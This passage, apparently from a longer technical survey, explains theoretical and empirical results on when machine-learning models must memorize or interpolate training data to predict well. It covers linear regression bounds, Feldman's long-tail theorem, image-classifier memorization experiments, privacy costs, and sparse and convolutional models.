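A method with a training error at the noise floor is provably not optimal, but the best such method has a total test error only about 0.3% above the optimum. Most of the test error is unavoidable. The data from 1,000 patients give information about only 1,000 of the 2,000 directions in which θ could point, and the prior gives none about the others, so half of the signal remains unpredictable. Rocks and Mehta (2020) identify the same source of error in *Memorizing without overfitting*, showing that a linear model can be biased even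 when it has exactly the same form as the truth, because the data sample its features incompletely. Excluding this unavoidable error of 0.5, the lowest test error is 0.0096, and keeping the training error at the noise floor raises it by 17%.

These excess errors are the lowest possible, achieved by a method designed to misfit the training data with as little harm to its predictions as possible. Ordinary methods do worse. Ridge regression with a penalty about nine times too strong also has a training error of 0.01, but its test error is 0.521, so its excess error is nearly seven times the minimum. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), a survey of the field, similarly warns that an overly cautious choice of penalty can lose the benefits of interpolation when there is little noise.

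In the lower rows of the table, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the training error. As the required training error grows, nearly all of the extra misfit is in the directions with the largest s, and the cost approaches 1/(1 + √γ)² times the training error, which is 0.17 times for γ = 2.

Cheng and colleagues prove a simpler linear bound in two steps. Every eigenvalue s is at least λ₋, so comparing the two integrals shows that the cost is at least ρ²λ₋/γ times the training error. They then show that ρ is at least (1 − 1/√2)/λ₊ whenever the training error is at least cσ⁴, where

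c = 2/(λ₋ + σ²).

Together, these give

Cost(ε) ≥ Cε², with C = (1 − 1/√2)²λ₋/(γλ₊²).

In the example, the bound applies from a training error of 0.0021 upward, about a fifth of the noise floor. The constant C is 0.00043, roughly 400 times smaller than the factor of 0.17, so the simple bound shows that the growth is at least linear but greatly understates its size. The main theorem as printed has λ₋² in place of λ₋ in the formula for c, but the proof supports the stronger version with λ₋. Since λ₋ is below 1, the printed version is also true but weaker, and it would apply only from 0.0115 upward, above the noise floor.

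### From linear methods to all methods

A bound for linear methods alone would not cover neural networks, because a network's output is not a linear function of its training labels. Cheng and colleagues show that when the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the same lower bound applies to every square-integrable method, meaning every method whose estimated weights have a finite expected squared length. Almost any method that someone would use meets this condition.

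The proof starts from the posterior mean. Under these assumptions, the test error of any method is a constant plus the method's average squared distance from the ridge solution. The best method is therefore the one closest to ridge regression among those with a training error of at least ε². A method can give any answer for each possible list of labels, so this optimization has infinitely many variables. Cheng and colleagues replace it with a finite one by drawing m random lists of labels and optimizing the method's answers on those lists only. The finite problem again has a quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint, so strong duality applies, and the optimal answers follow the linear formula A(ρ)y. Letting m grow extends the conclusion to all lists of labels.

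A shorter argument gives most of the result. In Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, the distance from the posterior mean is used directly, much as in the laboratory example. If two sets of weights are close together, their predictions on the training points must be close as well, so a method whose training error differs from that of the posterior mean must be some distance away from it. In the limit considered here, this gives

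excess error ≥ (√training error − √ridge training error)² / (1 + √γ)².

For a training error of 0.01 in the example, the bound is (0.1 − 0.0139)²/5.83, or about 0.0013. The exact minimum from the duality argument is 0.0017.

The bell-curve assumption matters only for nonlinear methods. A linear method's average errors depend on the prior only through its mean and covariance, so the bound for linear methods holds for many other priors. A nonlinear method may be able to exploit the prior's shape. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a prior with a single nonzero weight, where memorization is unnecessary.

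### The minimum-norm interpolator

When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them,

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

It is also where gradient descent on the squared training error ends up if all the weights start at zero, so a learner can have this preference without an explicit penalty. Its test error in the limit is

1 − 1/γ + σ²/(γ − 1).

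The first part, 1 − 1/γ, comes from the directions that the data don't cover, and the second comes from fitting the noise. For γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, the total is 0.5100, compared with 0.5096 for the best ridge regression. Exact interpolation therefore has an excess error of 0.0004. Cheng and colleagues give this excess as σ⁴/(γ(1 − 1/γ)³) for small noise, so it shrinks as γ grows. The survey reports that optimally tuned ridge regression dominates minimum-norm interpolation more generally. Under the theorem, the training error must be far below the noise floor, but it need not be zero.

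Interpolation still predicts better than any method that fits the training data much less closely. In the example, any method with a training error above about 0.0025, a quarter of the noise floor, has a higher test error than the minimum-norm interpolator. Stopping at the noise floor to avoid fitting noise gives a test error of at least 0.5113, which is worse than fitting every label exactly.

The comparison changes when there are only slightly more coefficients than data points. At γ = 1.1 and the same noise level, the interpolator's test error is 0.191, while that of the best ridge regression is 0.148. Rocks and Mehta trace this to directions that the training data barely sample. Fitting the noise exactly in such a direction requires very large weights, and the interpolator's test error diverges as γ approaches 1.

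### Why the true weights are not a counterexample

The theorem applies to methods, which have to calculate their weights from X and y. In the table, a method with a training error of 0.01 has a test error of at least 0.5113. The true θ, like any true function, has a training error at the noise floor and no test error, but this does not contradict the theorem. "Return the true θ" is not a method, because different values of θ can produce the same labels when the noise differs.

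A method could ignore the data and always return the same vector v of length 1. If θ equals v, the method predicts perfectly. But because the prior favors no direction, v is only a guess, and the method's average test error over the prior is 2, twice that of always predicting zero.

A more careful attempt uses the data to find weights that resemble the true ones. Suppose the prior and noise are Gaussian and the learner draws θ̂ at random from the posterior, the distribution of possible θ given the data. This θ̂ has the same distribution as the true θ, so its expected training error is also σ². But θ and θ̂ are scattered independently around the ridge solution, each at an expected squared distance of 0.5096, so the expected squared distance between them is twice that, 1.019. This learner therefore predicts slightly worse than one that always answers zero, even though its expected training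 error matches that of the true weights.

So a training error of σ² is not enough to ensure good predictions. The unfitted part of the labels would also have to be the actual noise, and with more weights than labels, every possible list of noise values is consistent with some θ. Ridge regression does better by leaving out only the small fraction of each component that is probably noise.

The bound averages over a prior, so a learner whose inductive bias happens to favor the true θ can still beat the bounds in the table. But when all directions are equally plausible, a bias that helps for some true weights does more harm for others.

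### Unequal measurements and kernels

Real measurements differ in scale and are often correlated. Cheng and colleagues extend the theorem to this case, with a result that depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the measurements' covariance matrix. Scaling the largest eigenvalue to 1, they show that the threshold is at most about

κσ⁴/(κσ² + 1 − 1/γ),

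and the constant C in the linear bound becomes κ times smaller. With κ = 100, γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, the exact version of the bound says only that the threshold is below 0.0056, a little over half of the noise floor. As κ grows without limit, the upper bound on the threshold rises to the noise floor itself and the guaranteed slope falls to zero. The real cost of not fitting may still be high, but the theorem no longer shows it.

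Cheng and colleagues therefore describe their bounds as vacuous for sparse covariances and for kernel regression, which fits curves by linear regression on a very large or infinite set of features. The features' eigenvalues typically shrink toward zero, so the condition number is infinite. Cheng and colleagues also leave classification open. Their proof requires both errors to be quadratic, but classification error is a count of mistakes. In addition, the best-known interpolating solution for classification, which separates the classes by the widest possible margin, is not linear in the labels.

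A later paper covers part of the kernel case. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, study kernel ridge regression, which breaks a function into components and captures a fraction of each, between 0 and 1, called its learnability. The learnabilities can't add up to more than n. Their formulas imply

training error / test error = (1 − sum of learnabilities / n)²,

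where both errors are measured against noisy labels. Linear regression is a special case. In the hospital example, the best ridge regression has learnabilities that add up to about 0.981n, so the ratio is about 0.0192². Multiplying it by the noisy test error of 0.5196 gives 0.000192, the same threshold as before.

Simon and colleagues consider tasks where the eigenvalues and the size of the target function's components both decline as powers of their rank. Under mild conditions on the two powers, any penalty that gives near-optimal test error also makes the training error much smaller than the test error. They call this obligatory rather than benign overfitting, because models that don't come close to interpolating the training data predict substantially worse. They found that standard image datasets meet the conditions when the kernel is derived from very wide convolutional networks, and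 that test error on these tasks was lowest when the training error was close to zero.

This result applies to kernels that the 2022 theorem does not cover, but it covers fewer methods. It only compares ridge penalties of different strengths, so it does not rule out a different kind of learner that fits badly and predicts well. It also assumes that the components behave like independent, normally distributed variables, which Simon and colleagues tested empirically but did not prove in general. They point out that the result cannot apply to every task, because if the labels are pure noise, the best prediction is zero and any fitting makes predictions worse.

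### Other priors and louder noise

Cheng and Barber extend the analysis of linear regression to almost any prior with a smooth, positive density. They summarize the prior by two numbers, both calculated from the distribution of the clean labels Xθ. The first, V, is the average variance of a clean label. The second, J, is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the density changes from point to point and is high for a spiky distribution. For any such prior, with at least as many weights as labels, the training error of the best method satisfies

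σ⁴/(V + σ²) ≤ best training error ≤ σ⁴/(1/J + σ²).

This holds for finite n and d and for all methods, linear or not. For the bell-curve prior used above, V tends to 1 and 1/J tends to 1 − 1/γ, so the upper bound becomes the approximate threshold from the 2022 theorem.

The conclusion reverses as the noise grows. If σ² is at most 1/J, any method with a training error above Jσ⁴ has a positive excess error. If σ² is at least V, any method with a training error below σ² − V has a positive excess error, so the mistake is then fitting too closely. For γ = 2, 1/J is 0.5 and V is 1. The best training error, calculated exactly, is 2% of the noise floor for σ² = 0.01, 15% for σ² = 0.1, 56% for σ² = 1 and 82% for σ² = 4. At σ² = 4, the minimum-norm interpolator has a test error of 4.5, far worse than always predicting zero, while the best ridge regression has a test error of 0.91.

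Between the two limits, the best training error relative to the noise floor can rise and fall as the noise increases, and Cheng and Barber leave a clean description of this range as an open problem. The range is narrow for the bell-curve prior but much wider for priors concentrated near low-dimensional structure, such as approximately sparse weights. For those priors, 1/J is very small, so their proof that memorization is necessary applies only when there is almost no noise.

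## Rare cases in long-tailed data

The regression theorem of Cheng and colleagues does not cover classification. Vitaly Feldman's earlier paper, *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves a theorem that does, for data in which rare cases make up a large share of the total. The theorem shows that each training example a learner gets wrong raises its expected error on new data.

A large collection of bird photographs might contain thousands of pigeons, a few dozen herons and a single kiwi, along with single pictures of ordinary birds from odd angles or in bad light. In long-tailed data like this, each rare kind is a tiny part of the collection, but together the rare kinds can be a large part of it.

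### The price of a missed example

Feldman's model divides the inputs into N subpopulations. In the simplest version, each subpopulation is a single point. Each subpopulation has one correct label and a frequency α, the probability that a random draw comes from it. The learner does not know the frequencies, which are drawn independently from a list of possible values and then rescaled to add up to 1. The labels come from a separate prior. The learner sees n labeled draws, and its test error is its error rate on new, correctly labeled draws from the same distribution.

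The simplest form of the theorem is

excess error ≥ τ × (number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong),

where both sides are averages over the prior and the sample, and

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here E is an average over the possible frequencies of a subpopulation. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in the sample with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, and τ is the average of α weighted by those probabilities. So τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

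The proof works on one sample at a time. Given the sample, a learner's expected test error is the sum over subpopulations of the probability that the learner gets the label wrong times the subpopulation's expected frequency. Because frequencies and labels have separate priors, the labels carry no information about the frequencies, so a subpopulation's expected frequency depends only on how often it appeared. For one that appeared once, it is τ. The sample contains the correct label of every subpopulation in it, so the best learner makes no mistakes on those, and it gives each unseen subpopulation its most probable label. Any other learner does no better on the unseen subpopulations, on average, and its expected error rises by τ for each once-seen example it mislabels. Mislabeling a subpopulation that appeared more often adds at least as much error, and the full theorem includes those terms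 too.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally frequent subpopulations and 10,000 draws. The expected number that appear exactly once is 10,000 × (1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 3,680. Every frequency is 1/10,000, so τ is also 1/10,000. A learner that misclassifies all the once-seen examples and no others has a training error of about 37%, and its test error is about 37 percentage points higher than the best possible.

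### Outliers and useful rare cases

When subpopulations vary in frequency, an example seen only once may come from one that will appear again in the test data or from one so rare that it almost certainly won't. The table compares three populations, with 10,000 draws from each.

| Subpopulations | Once-seen examples | τ | Excess error from missing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with frequency 1/10,000 | 3,680 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
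| 5,000 with frequency 1/10,000 and 50 million with frequency 1/100,000,000 | 6,840 | 0.000027 | 0.18 |
| 100 with frequency 1/200 and 50 million with frequency 1/100,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.00005 |

The second row is a mixture that Feldman uses. About 1,840 of its once-seen examples come from the more frequent subpopulations, and the other 5,000 are outliers. Someone who knew which were which could ignore the outliers and increase the error by only 0.00005. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds after seeing each example once, so it has to fit all 6,840 to avoid increasing its error by 0.18, even though most of the labels it memorizes barely improve its predictions.

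In the third row, a learner can get half of its training examples wrong with almost no excess error. If the labels are unpredictable, its test error is still high because half of all new examples come from subpopulations it has never seen, but no other learner does noticeably better. So a large number of rare cases isn't enough to make fitting the training data necessary. A substantial share of the data must come from subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n, which may appear only once in training but are still common enough to affect test error.

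Zipf's law, a standard description of long-tailed data, meets this condition. Under it, the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 draws, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the sample consists of once-seen examples and that τ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses the labels of the once-seen examples has an excess error of about 7 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

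### From fitting to memorizing

The theorem holds for any label prior, including one in which some labels predict others. How predictable the labels are determines whether a learner has to memorize an example in order to fit it. The memorization score of a training example is

P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it).

Both probabilities refer to the model's prediction on that same example. Averaged over the training set, the score is essentially the difference between test error and training error.

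Suppose the worked example has ten equally likely labels, and one subpopulation's label carries no information about another's. A model then has a 10% chance of correctly labeling a subpopulation that was not in its training set, so fitting a once-seen example perfectly requires a memorization score of 0.9. A learner that memorizes nothing gets 90% of the 3,680 once-seen examples wrong, and its excess error is 0.33. The result applies to every learner, including every neural network, because the proof uses only the learner's predictions.

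A learner with the right inductive bias doesn't need to memorize rare cases if the labels follow a pattern across subpopulations. For example, if the task is to say whether a bird has feathers, it can label the kiwi correctly without memorizing it. But that learner also gets the kiwi right in training, so it isn't an example of fitting badly and predicting well.

As in linear regression, the bound is an average over a prior, so inductive bias can compensate for examples the learner did not fit. In the worked example, about 3,680 subpopulations never appear in the sample, and the best learner gets 90% of those wrong on average. A learner whose built-in preferences matched the true labels of all these subpopulations would gain 0.33, nearly enough to make up for missing every once-seen example. Such a match is extremely unlikely under the prior, but real labels may be much more regular than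 under the prior.

Incorrect labels weaken the bound but don't remove it. Feldman multiplies the error added by each missed example by a margin, which is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If a random label replaces the correct one in 20% of cases, the margin in the worked example is 0.8, and missing all the once-seen examples still adds at least 0.29 to the error. The learner has to fit a suspicious label when it has no other evidence, but it should not fit a wrong label that appears among many correctly labeled members of the same subpopulation, because it can use them to detect the mistake.

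### When members of a subpopulation differ

Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so being wrong on a training photograph does not by itself affect the test error. Feldman points out that one can change any learner's answers on only the training points, giving it a training error of 100% and practically the same test error as before.

To extend the theorem to such data, he assumes that the learner treats a training example much like other members of its subpopulation. He calls this coupling and measures it with a number λ between 0 and 1. The distributions of the learner's answers on the training example and on a new member may differ by at most 1 − λ. The lower bound is then λτ for each once-seen example the learner misses. If λ is 0.9 in the worked example, missing all of them adds at least 0.33 to the error, instead of 0.37.

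The nearest-neighbor rule has full coupling if every member of a subpopulation is closer to the other members than to anything outside it. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions, when the subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. For neural networks, he argues only that coupling is likely, because their internal representations behave somewhat like both of these methods. Applying the theorem to networks on realistic inputs therefore requires assuming that training produces coupling.

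### Storing the whole input

Feldman's theorem concerns labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) shows that an accurate model may also have to contain most of the information in the inputs it saw only once, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their problems, each input is a string of bits. Members of a subpopulation share the values of a small fraction of the bits, and the rest are random. Suppose 400 of 10,000 bits are shared. A learner with only one example can't identify the shared bits, but it can compare a new input with the whole string. Another member of the subpopulation matches the example on about 5,200 bits, and an unrelated input matches it on about 5,000. Chance variation is only about 50 bits, so the comparison is reliable. If the model has kept only 1,000 of the bits,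 the expected matches fall to 520 and 500, with chance variation of about 16, and the comparison often fails.

Brown and colleagues prove that in problems like this, every learner whose error is close to the best possible produces a model containing a constant fraction of all the information in the sample, most of it irrelevant. The proof assumes that the subpopulations are independent. This is a simplification for real text or images, but they expect weaker results to hold without the assumption. The proof also covers only how much information the model contains, not whether an attacker could extract it. In their experiments on synthetic data, however, simple attacks on small neural networks recovered once-seen examples very successfully.

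*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to subpopulations with several examples, which reduce the need for storage. In the bit-string problem, each further example reduces the irrelevant information that the model must contain by a factor of about four. A bit on which two members differ can't be one of the shared ones, so the learner can discard it. When the subpopulations are bell-shaped clouds of points, ten examples reduce the requirement only about tenfold, as long as the number of dimensions is large enough. Simple learning methods come close to the minimum in both cases.

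### Removing memorized examples from image datasets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on labeled images of handwritten digits from MNIST and labeled photographs of objects from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Measuring the memorization score by leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs, so they trained 4,000 networks for MNIST, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, training each network on a random 70% of the data. For every image, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

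On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. The images with the highest scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones. Removing the 32% and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Dividing the 3.4-point drop by the number of images removed gives about 0.11/n per memorized image, roughly a quarter of the 0.47/n in Feldman's Zipf example. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows ImageNet's true subpopulations and many of the removed images were probably outliers.

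The theory also predicts, more specifically, that individual memorized images should help the network with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in those pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
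|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs, as expected for a dataset with little variety and many examples of each digit. On CIFAR-100, removing all the training images in the pairs (at most 1,015 of 50,000) lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss, so the memorized images hardly helped with anything other than their own rare cases.

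This effect would probably be smaller on new data, for two reasons. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on the same test set they used to measure the drop. Also, some of the pairs are near-duplicates or come from the same series of photographs, especially on CIFAR-100. These pairs tend to have the strongest effects, above 40 points, but more than 80% of the effects are weaker than that and typically involve images that look similar without coming from the same series.

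Removing an image is also different from failing to fit it, because a network that trains on an image and still gets its label wrong may have learned something useful from it. The experiments therefore show that memorized examples carry information the network needs, but they do not directly measure how a high training error affects predictions.

Another experiment seemed to contradict the theory. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that some forms of regularization, which discourage complicated fits, made networks worse at fitting random labels but barely changed their test accuracy on true labels. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks were still memorizing, because they fit the true training labels almost perfectly although their test accuracy was at most 78%. Only two techniques left a visible training error, of about 3%, and they were also the only two for which test accuracy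 clearly fell as networks got worse at fitting random labels.

The figures for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 come from ResNet50, a standard network design in 2020. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found similar sets of memorized images with three other designs, and the differences mostly followed differences in accuracy. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) used the score and found that the more strongly a network has memorized a set of examples, the harder it generally is to remove their influence after training. This supports the score as a measure of an example's influence, but it doesn't update the removal results. The 2020 percentages describe image classifiers of that period and may not hold for current models.

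### What private training loses

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a model, also limits memorization. Feldman shows that with ten equally likely, unrelated labels, a private learner correctly labels an example it has seen once with probability at most exp(ε)/10 + δ. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, this limit is 27%, so the excess error in the worked example is at least 0.27. Unlike the inequality between training and test error for private methods, this result shows how much less accurate a private learner must be than the best possible method. With ten labels, the bound exceeds 1 when ε is above about 2.3, so it gives no information at the common setting of ε = 8.

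Feldman cites early measurements by Papernot and colleagues (2017), who trained the same models with and without privacy. Privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Better methods may since have closed part of this gap, but Feldman expects some of it to remain on long-tailed data.

These are overall averages, and the theory predicts that accuracy should fall most on rare cases. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot found that the images that private models got wrong and ordinary models got right were mostly unusual ones or outliers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training reduced accuracy more for groups with less representation in the data. Hooker and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compressed networks, which also leaves less room for memorization.

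Feldman calculates how large such differences could be for a learner whose memorization scores cannot exceed 0.5. With ten labels, this limit reduces accuracy as much as label privacy at ε of about 1.8. Each group below follows Zipf's law.

| Group | Training examples | Subpopulations | Best possible error | Added error from limited memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
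| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Large but more varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Under the same privacy rule, the small group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the large one, and it already had the higher error. The varied group loses about as much as the small one, even though it has as many examples as the large one. A group can therefore lose accuracy because its members differ more from one another, even if it is well represented. These are predictions of the model, not measurements of real groups. Real private training also adds noise, which can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorization.

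### Combining rare features

In Feldman's model, memorizing an example helps only with its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that memorization can also help with combinations of rare features that never appeared together in training.

The first example is linear regression in which each input contains a few features from a very long list, some common and many rare. The learner is again the minimum-norm solution. Many training inputs contain only common features, so the learner can determine those features' weights. If another input contains the same common features and one rare feature, subtracting the common features' contribution from its label leaves the rare feature's contribution. One such input is therefore enough to learn the rare weight, exactly if there is no noise and otherwise with an error of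 about the size of the noise.

Because the model adds up contributions, it can then predict for an input that combines several rare features. If the noise has variance σ² and each of t rare features appeared once, the squared error from those features is about tσ², apart from a logarithmic factor. Errors from a bad fit also add up. If a learner has the correct weights for the common features but leaves an error of 2 on the only example of a rare feature, its weight for that feature is off by 2, and so is every later prediction that uses it. Two such features can together produce an error of 4.

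The theory covers only linear models, so Zhou and colleagues also tested small neural networks. Each input was three images, mostly handwritten digits, and the networks had to predict the sum of their values. They added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and assigned them the values 0 to 9. Each character image appeared in only one training example. The test inputs contained two of these images together, which never happened in training.

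Three of the networks processed each image separately and then combined the results by addition, with a linear layer, or with a two-layer network. A fourth, the cross-channel network, mixed the three images from its first layer onward. Zhou and colleagues trained each network once without weight decay and once with strong weight decay to discourage memorization.

| Network | Training loss, no decay | Test loss, no decay | Training loss, strong decay | Test loss, strong decay |
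|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0004 | 0.176 | 0.0245 | 2.874 |
| Linear | 0.0004 | 0.166 | 0.0505 | 1.554 |
| Two-layer | 0.0010 | 0.135 | 0.0264 | 0.645 |
| Cross-channel | 0.0023 | 22.967 | 0.0375 | 23.651 |

For the three networks that read images separately, weight decay raised the training loss only slightly but made the test loss 5 to 16 times higher. Failures on rare cases can have little effect on the average training loss. With 32,000 sums in the training set, as in a closely related experiment, a squared error of 20 on each of ten examples would raise the average by only 0.006. The cross-channel network fitted its training data closely and still failed on the new combinations, so memorization helped only when the architecture could reuse what the network had memorized.

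The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of memorization, since strong weight decay may also make a network worse at reading ordinary digits. The networks and the task are also small. Zhou and colleagues add that memorization can hurt predictions on new combinations if a rare feature has the wrong label or happened to occur alongside something irrelevant.

### Telling rare cases from mistakes

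Memorization would be less harmful if a learner could keep the useful rare examples and ignore the mislabeled ones. But both kinds get high memorization scores, and *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, notes that some examples from the tail do not significantly affect any test example. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue that researchers too often group unusual and erroneous examples together. Privacy methods that suppress both kinds therefore discard examples that matter for fairness to small groups.

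In Feldman's model, no learner can make this distinction from a single example, because the rest of the data provides no evidence about it. Real examples often share features with others, which can provide such evidence. Li and colleagues describe tests, based on work by Carlini and colleagues, that use it, for example by checking whether separately trained models agree on an example. Models should agree more often on a valid but unusual picture of a heron than on one mislabeled "kiwi". The amount of memorization needed therefore depends on how isolated the rare cases are.

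## Sparse and convolutional models on noisy data

In linear regression and on long-tailed data, a learner had to fit the training labels closely because each label contained information that no other label provided. It doesn't have to when the true function has a simple structure that the learner's inductive bias favors. Many labels then depend on the same few unknowns, so the learner can average out the noise instead of fitting it, and the best model can have a training error near the noise floor.

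### Ten relevant measurements among 10,000

Suppose a study records 10,000 measurements for each of 1,000 patients, and only ten of the measurements affect the outcome, each with a true weight of 1. The measurements are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Each label contains noise with variance 1, so the noise floor is 1. As in the hospital example, training error uses the noisy labels and test error uses noise-free values. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 10, because ten weights of 1 produce a signal with variance 10.

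A learner that assumes only a few weights are nonzero can find them by scoring each measurement. The score is the product of the measurement and the label, averaged over all patients, and it is typically within about 0.11 of the true weight. The ten relevant measurements therefore score close to 1, while the highest score among the others is usually a little over 0.4. Keeping only the measurements that score above 0.6 selects exactly the right ten in more than 99% of samples. Least squares on those ten then has a training error of about 0.99 and a test error of about 0.01.

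The usual method for such problems is the lasso, which minimizes the training error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. If s of the d true weights are nonzero, the lasso's test error is of order

σ² s log(d) / n,

which is 10 × 9.2 / 1,000 here, or about 0.09, up to a constant factor. *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (2021) describes the lasso's rate as minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better rate in the worst case.

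The table compares several methods on this problem. The values for the lasso, ridge regression and both interpolators come from formulas that are exact in the limit of large samples.

| Method | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the ten selected measurements | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lasso with the best penalty | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 | 0.53 |
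| Ridge regression with the best penalty | 0.10 | 9.10 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0 | 9.11 |

The lasso keeps the ten relevant measurements and about 80 irrelevant ones, which get small weights. Most of its test error comes from the penalty, which shrinks each of the ten true weights by about 9%.

The minimum-norm interpolator fits every label and predicts hardly better than a model that always answers zero. The earlier formula for its test error assumed a signal variance of 1. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the general version:

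r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1),

where r² is the sum of the squared true weights and γ is again d/n. With r² = 10 and γ = 10, the first term is 9 and the second is 0.11. The formula contains only the total r², so ten weights of 1 are exactly as hard for this method as 10,000 weights of about 0.03. The method treats all directions alike. It recovers about a tenth of each true weight, on average, and spreads many small weights over measurements that have no effect.

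The method in the third row of the table has the same preference as the lasso but must match every label exactly, which takes about 1,000 nonzero weights. Comparing the two isolates the effect of fitting the noise, which raises the test error to five times the lasso's. *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data* proves that the method's error is of order σ²/log(d/n), which is about 0.43 here. This error shrinks so slowly that halving it would require raising the ratio of measurements to patients from 10 to 100. The lasso's error, by contrast, is almost inversely proportional to the number of patients.

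These results are consistent with the lower bound that Cheng and colleagues proved for linear regression, because that bound averages over a prior without structure. In the bell-curve version of that prior with the same total signal, each of the 10,000 weights has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a weight of 1 is more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. When the true weights are drawn from this prior, no method, including the lasso, has an average test error below 9.10. The lasso's test error of 0.10 is for sparse true weights, which almost never occur under the prior.

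The lasso's advantage also depends on the outcomes being sparse in the variables that were recorded. If the study had recorded 10,000 random mixtures of the measurements instead, the same outcomes would depend on thousands of small weights. The lasso would then lose its advantage, while the minimum-norm interpolator would do no worse than before.

### Filter size as the strength of a bias

*Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation* (Aerni, Milanta and colleagues, 2023) studies a kind of structure other than sparsity, in which a function depends on small neighborhoods of the input, as when a few adjacent pixels determine what an image shows. Its theorems concern kernel ridge regression, where the kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are.

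Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A convolutional kernel compares two inputs by cutting each into overlapping patches of q neighboring entries, applying a nonlinear function to the similarity of each pair of corresponding patches, and averaging the results over all d positions. The patch length q is the filter size. The learner can combine entries nonlinearly only if they fit in the same patch, so a smaller filter gives a stronger bias.

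In the main example, the true function is the product of the first two entries, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. Since these entries are neighbors, a small filter matches the function's structure. The labels also contain Gaussian noise.

The theorems describe what happens as d grows. The sample size n grows as a power of d, here d², and the filter size grows as d^β, where β is between 0 and 1 and a small β means a strong bias. In the example, the noise variance shrinks as d^−0.6. For d = 1,000, there are a million training points and, ignoring constant factors, the noise variance is about 0.016.

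### Where exact fitting becomes harmful

Aerni and colleagues split the test error, measured against noise-free values, into two parts. The squared bias is the error that would remain if the learner averaged its predictions over many draws of the noise. (This statistical bias is different from inductive bias.) The variance is the error that the noise in one sample causes.

A smaller filter lowers the squared bias because it concentrates the kernel on local patterns. As the filter shrinks, the variance rises and falls repeatedly, but its low points get higher. A strong inductive bias therefore makes the interpolator better on clean data and more sensitive to noise.

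The table gives the rates that follow from the theorem for three filter sizes. If the error scales as n^−0.35, a hundredfold increase in n, with the inputs growing tenfold in length, divides the error by about 5.

| β | Filter size at d = 1,000 | Interpolator's squared bias | Interpolator's variance | Interpolator's test error | Best ridge test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | n^−0.70 | n^−0.35 | n^−0.35 | n^−0.475 |
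| 0.6 | 63 | n^−0.40 | n^−0.40 | n^−0.40 | n^−0.40 |
| 0.8 | 251 | n^−0.20 | n^−0.40 | n^−0.20 | n^−0.20 |

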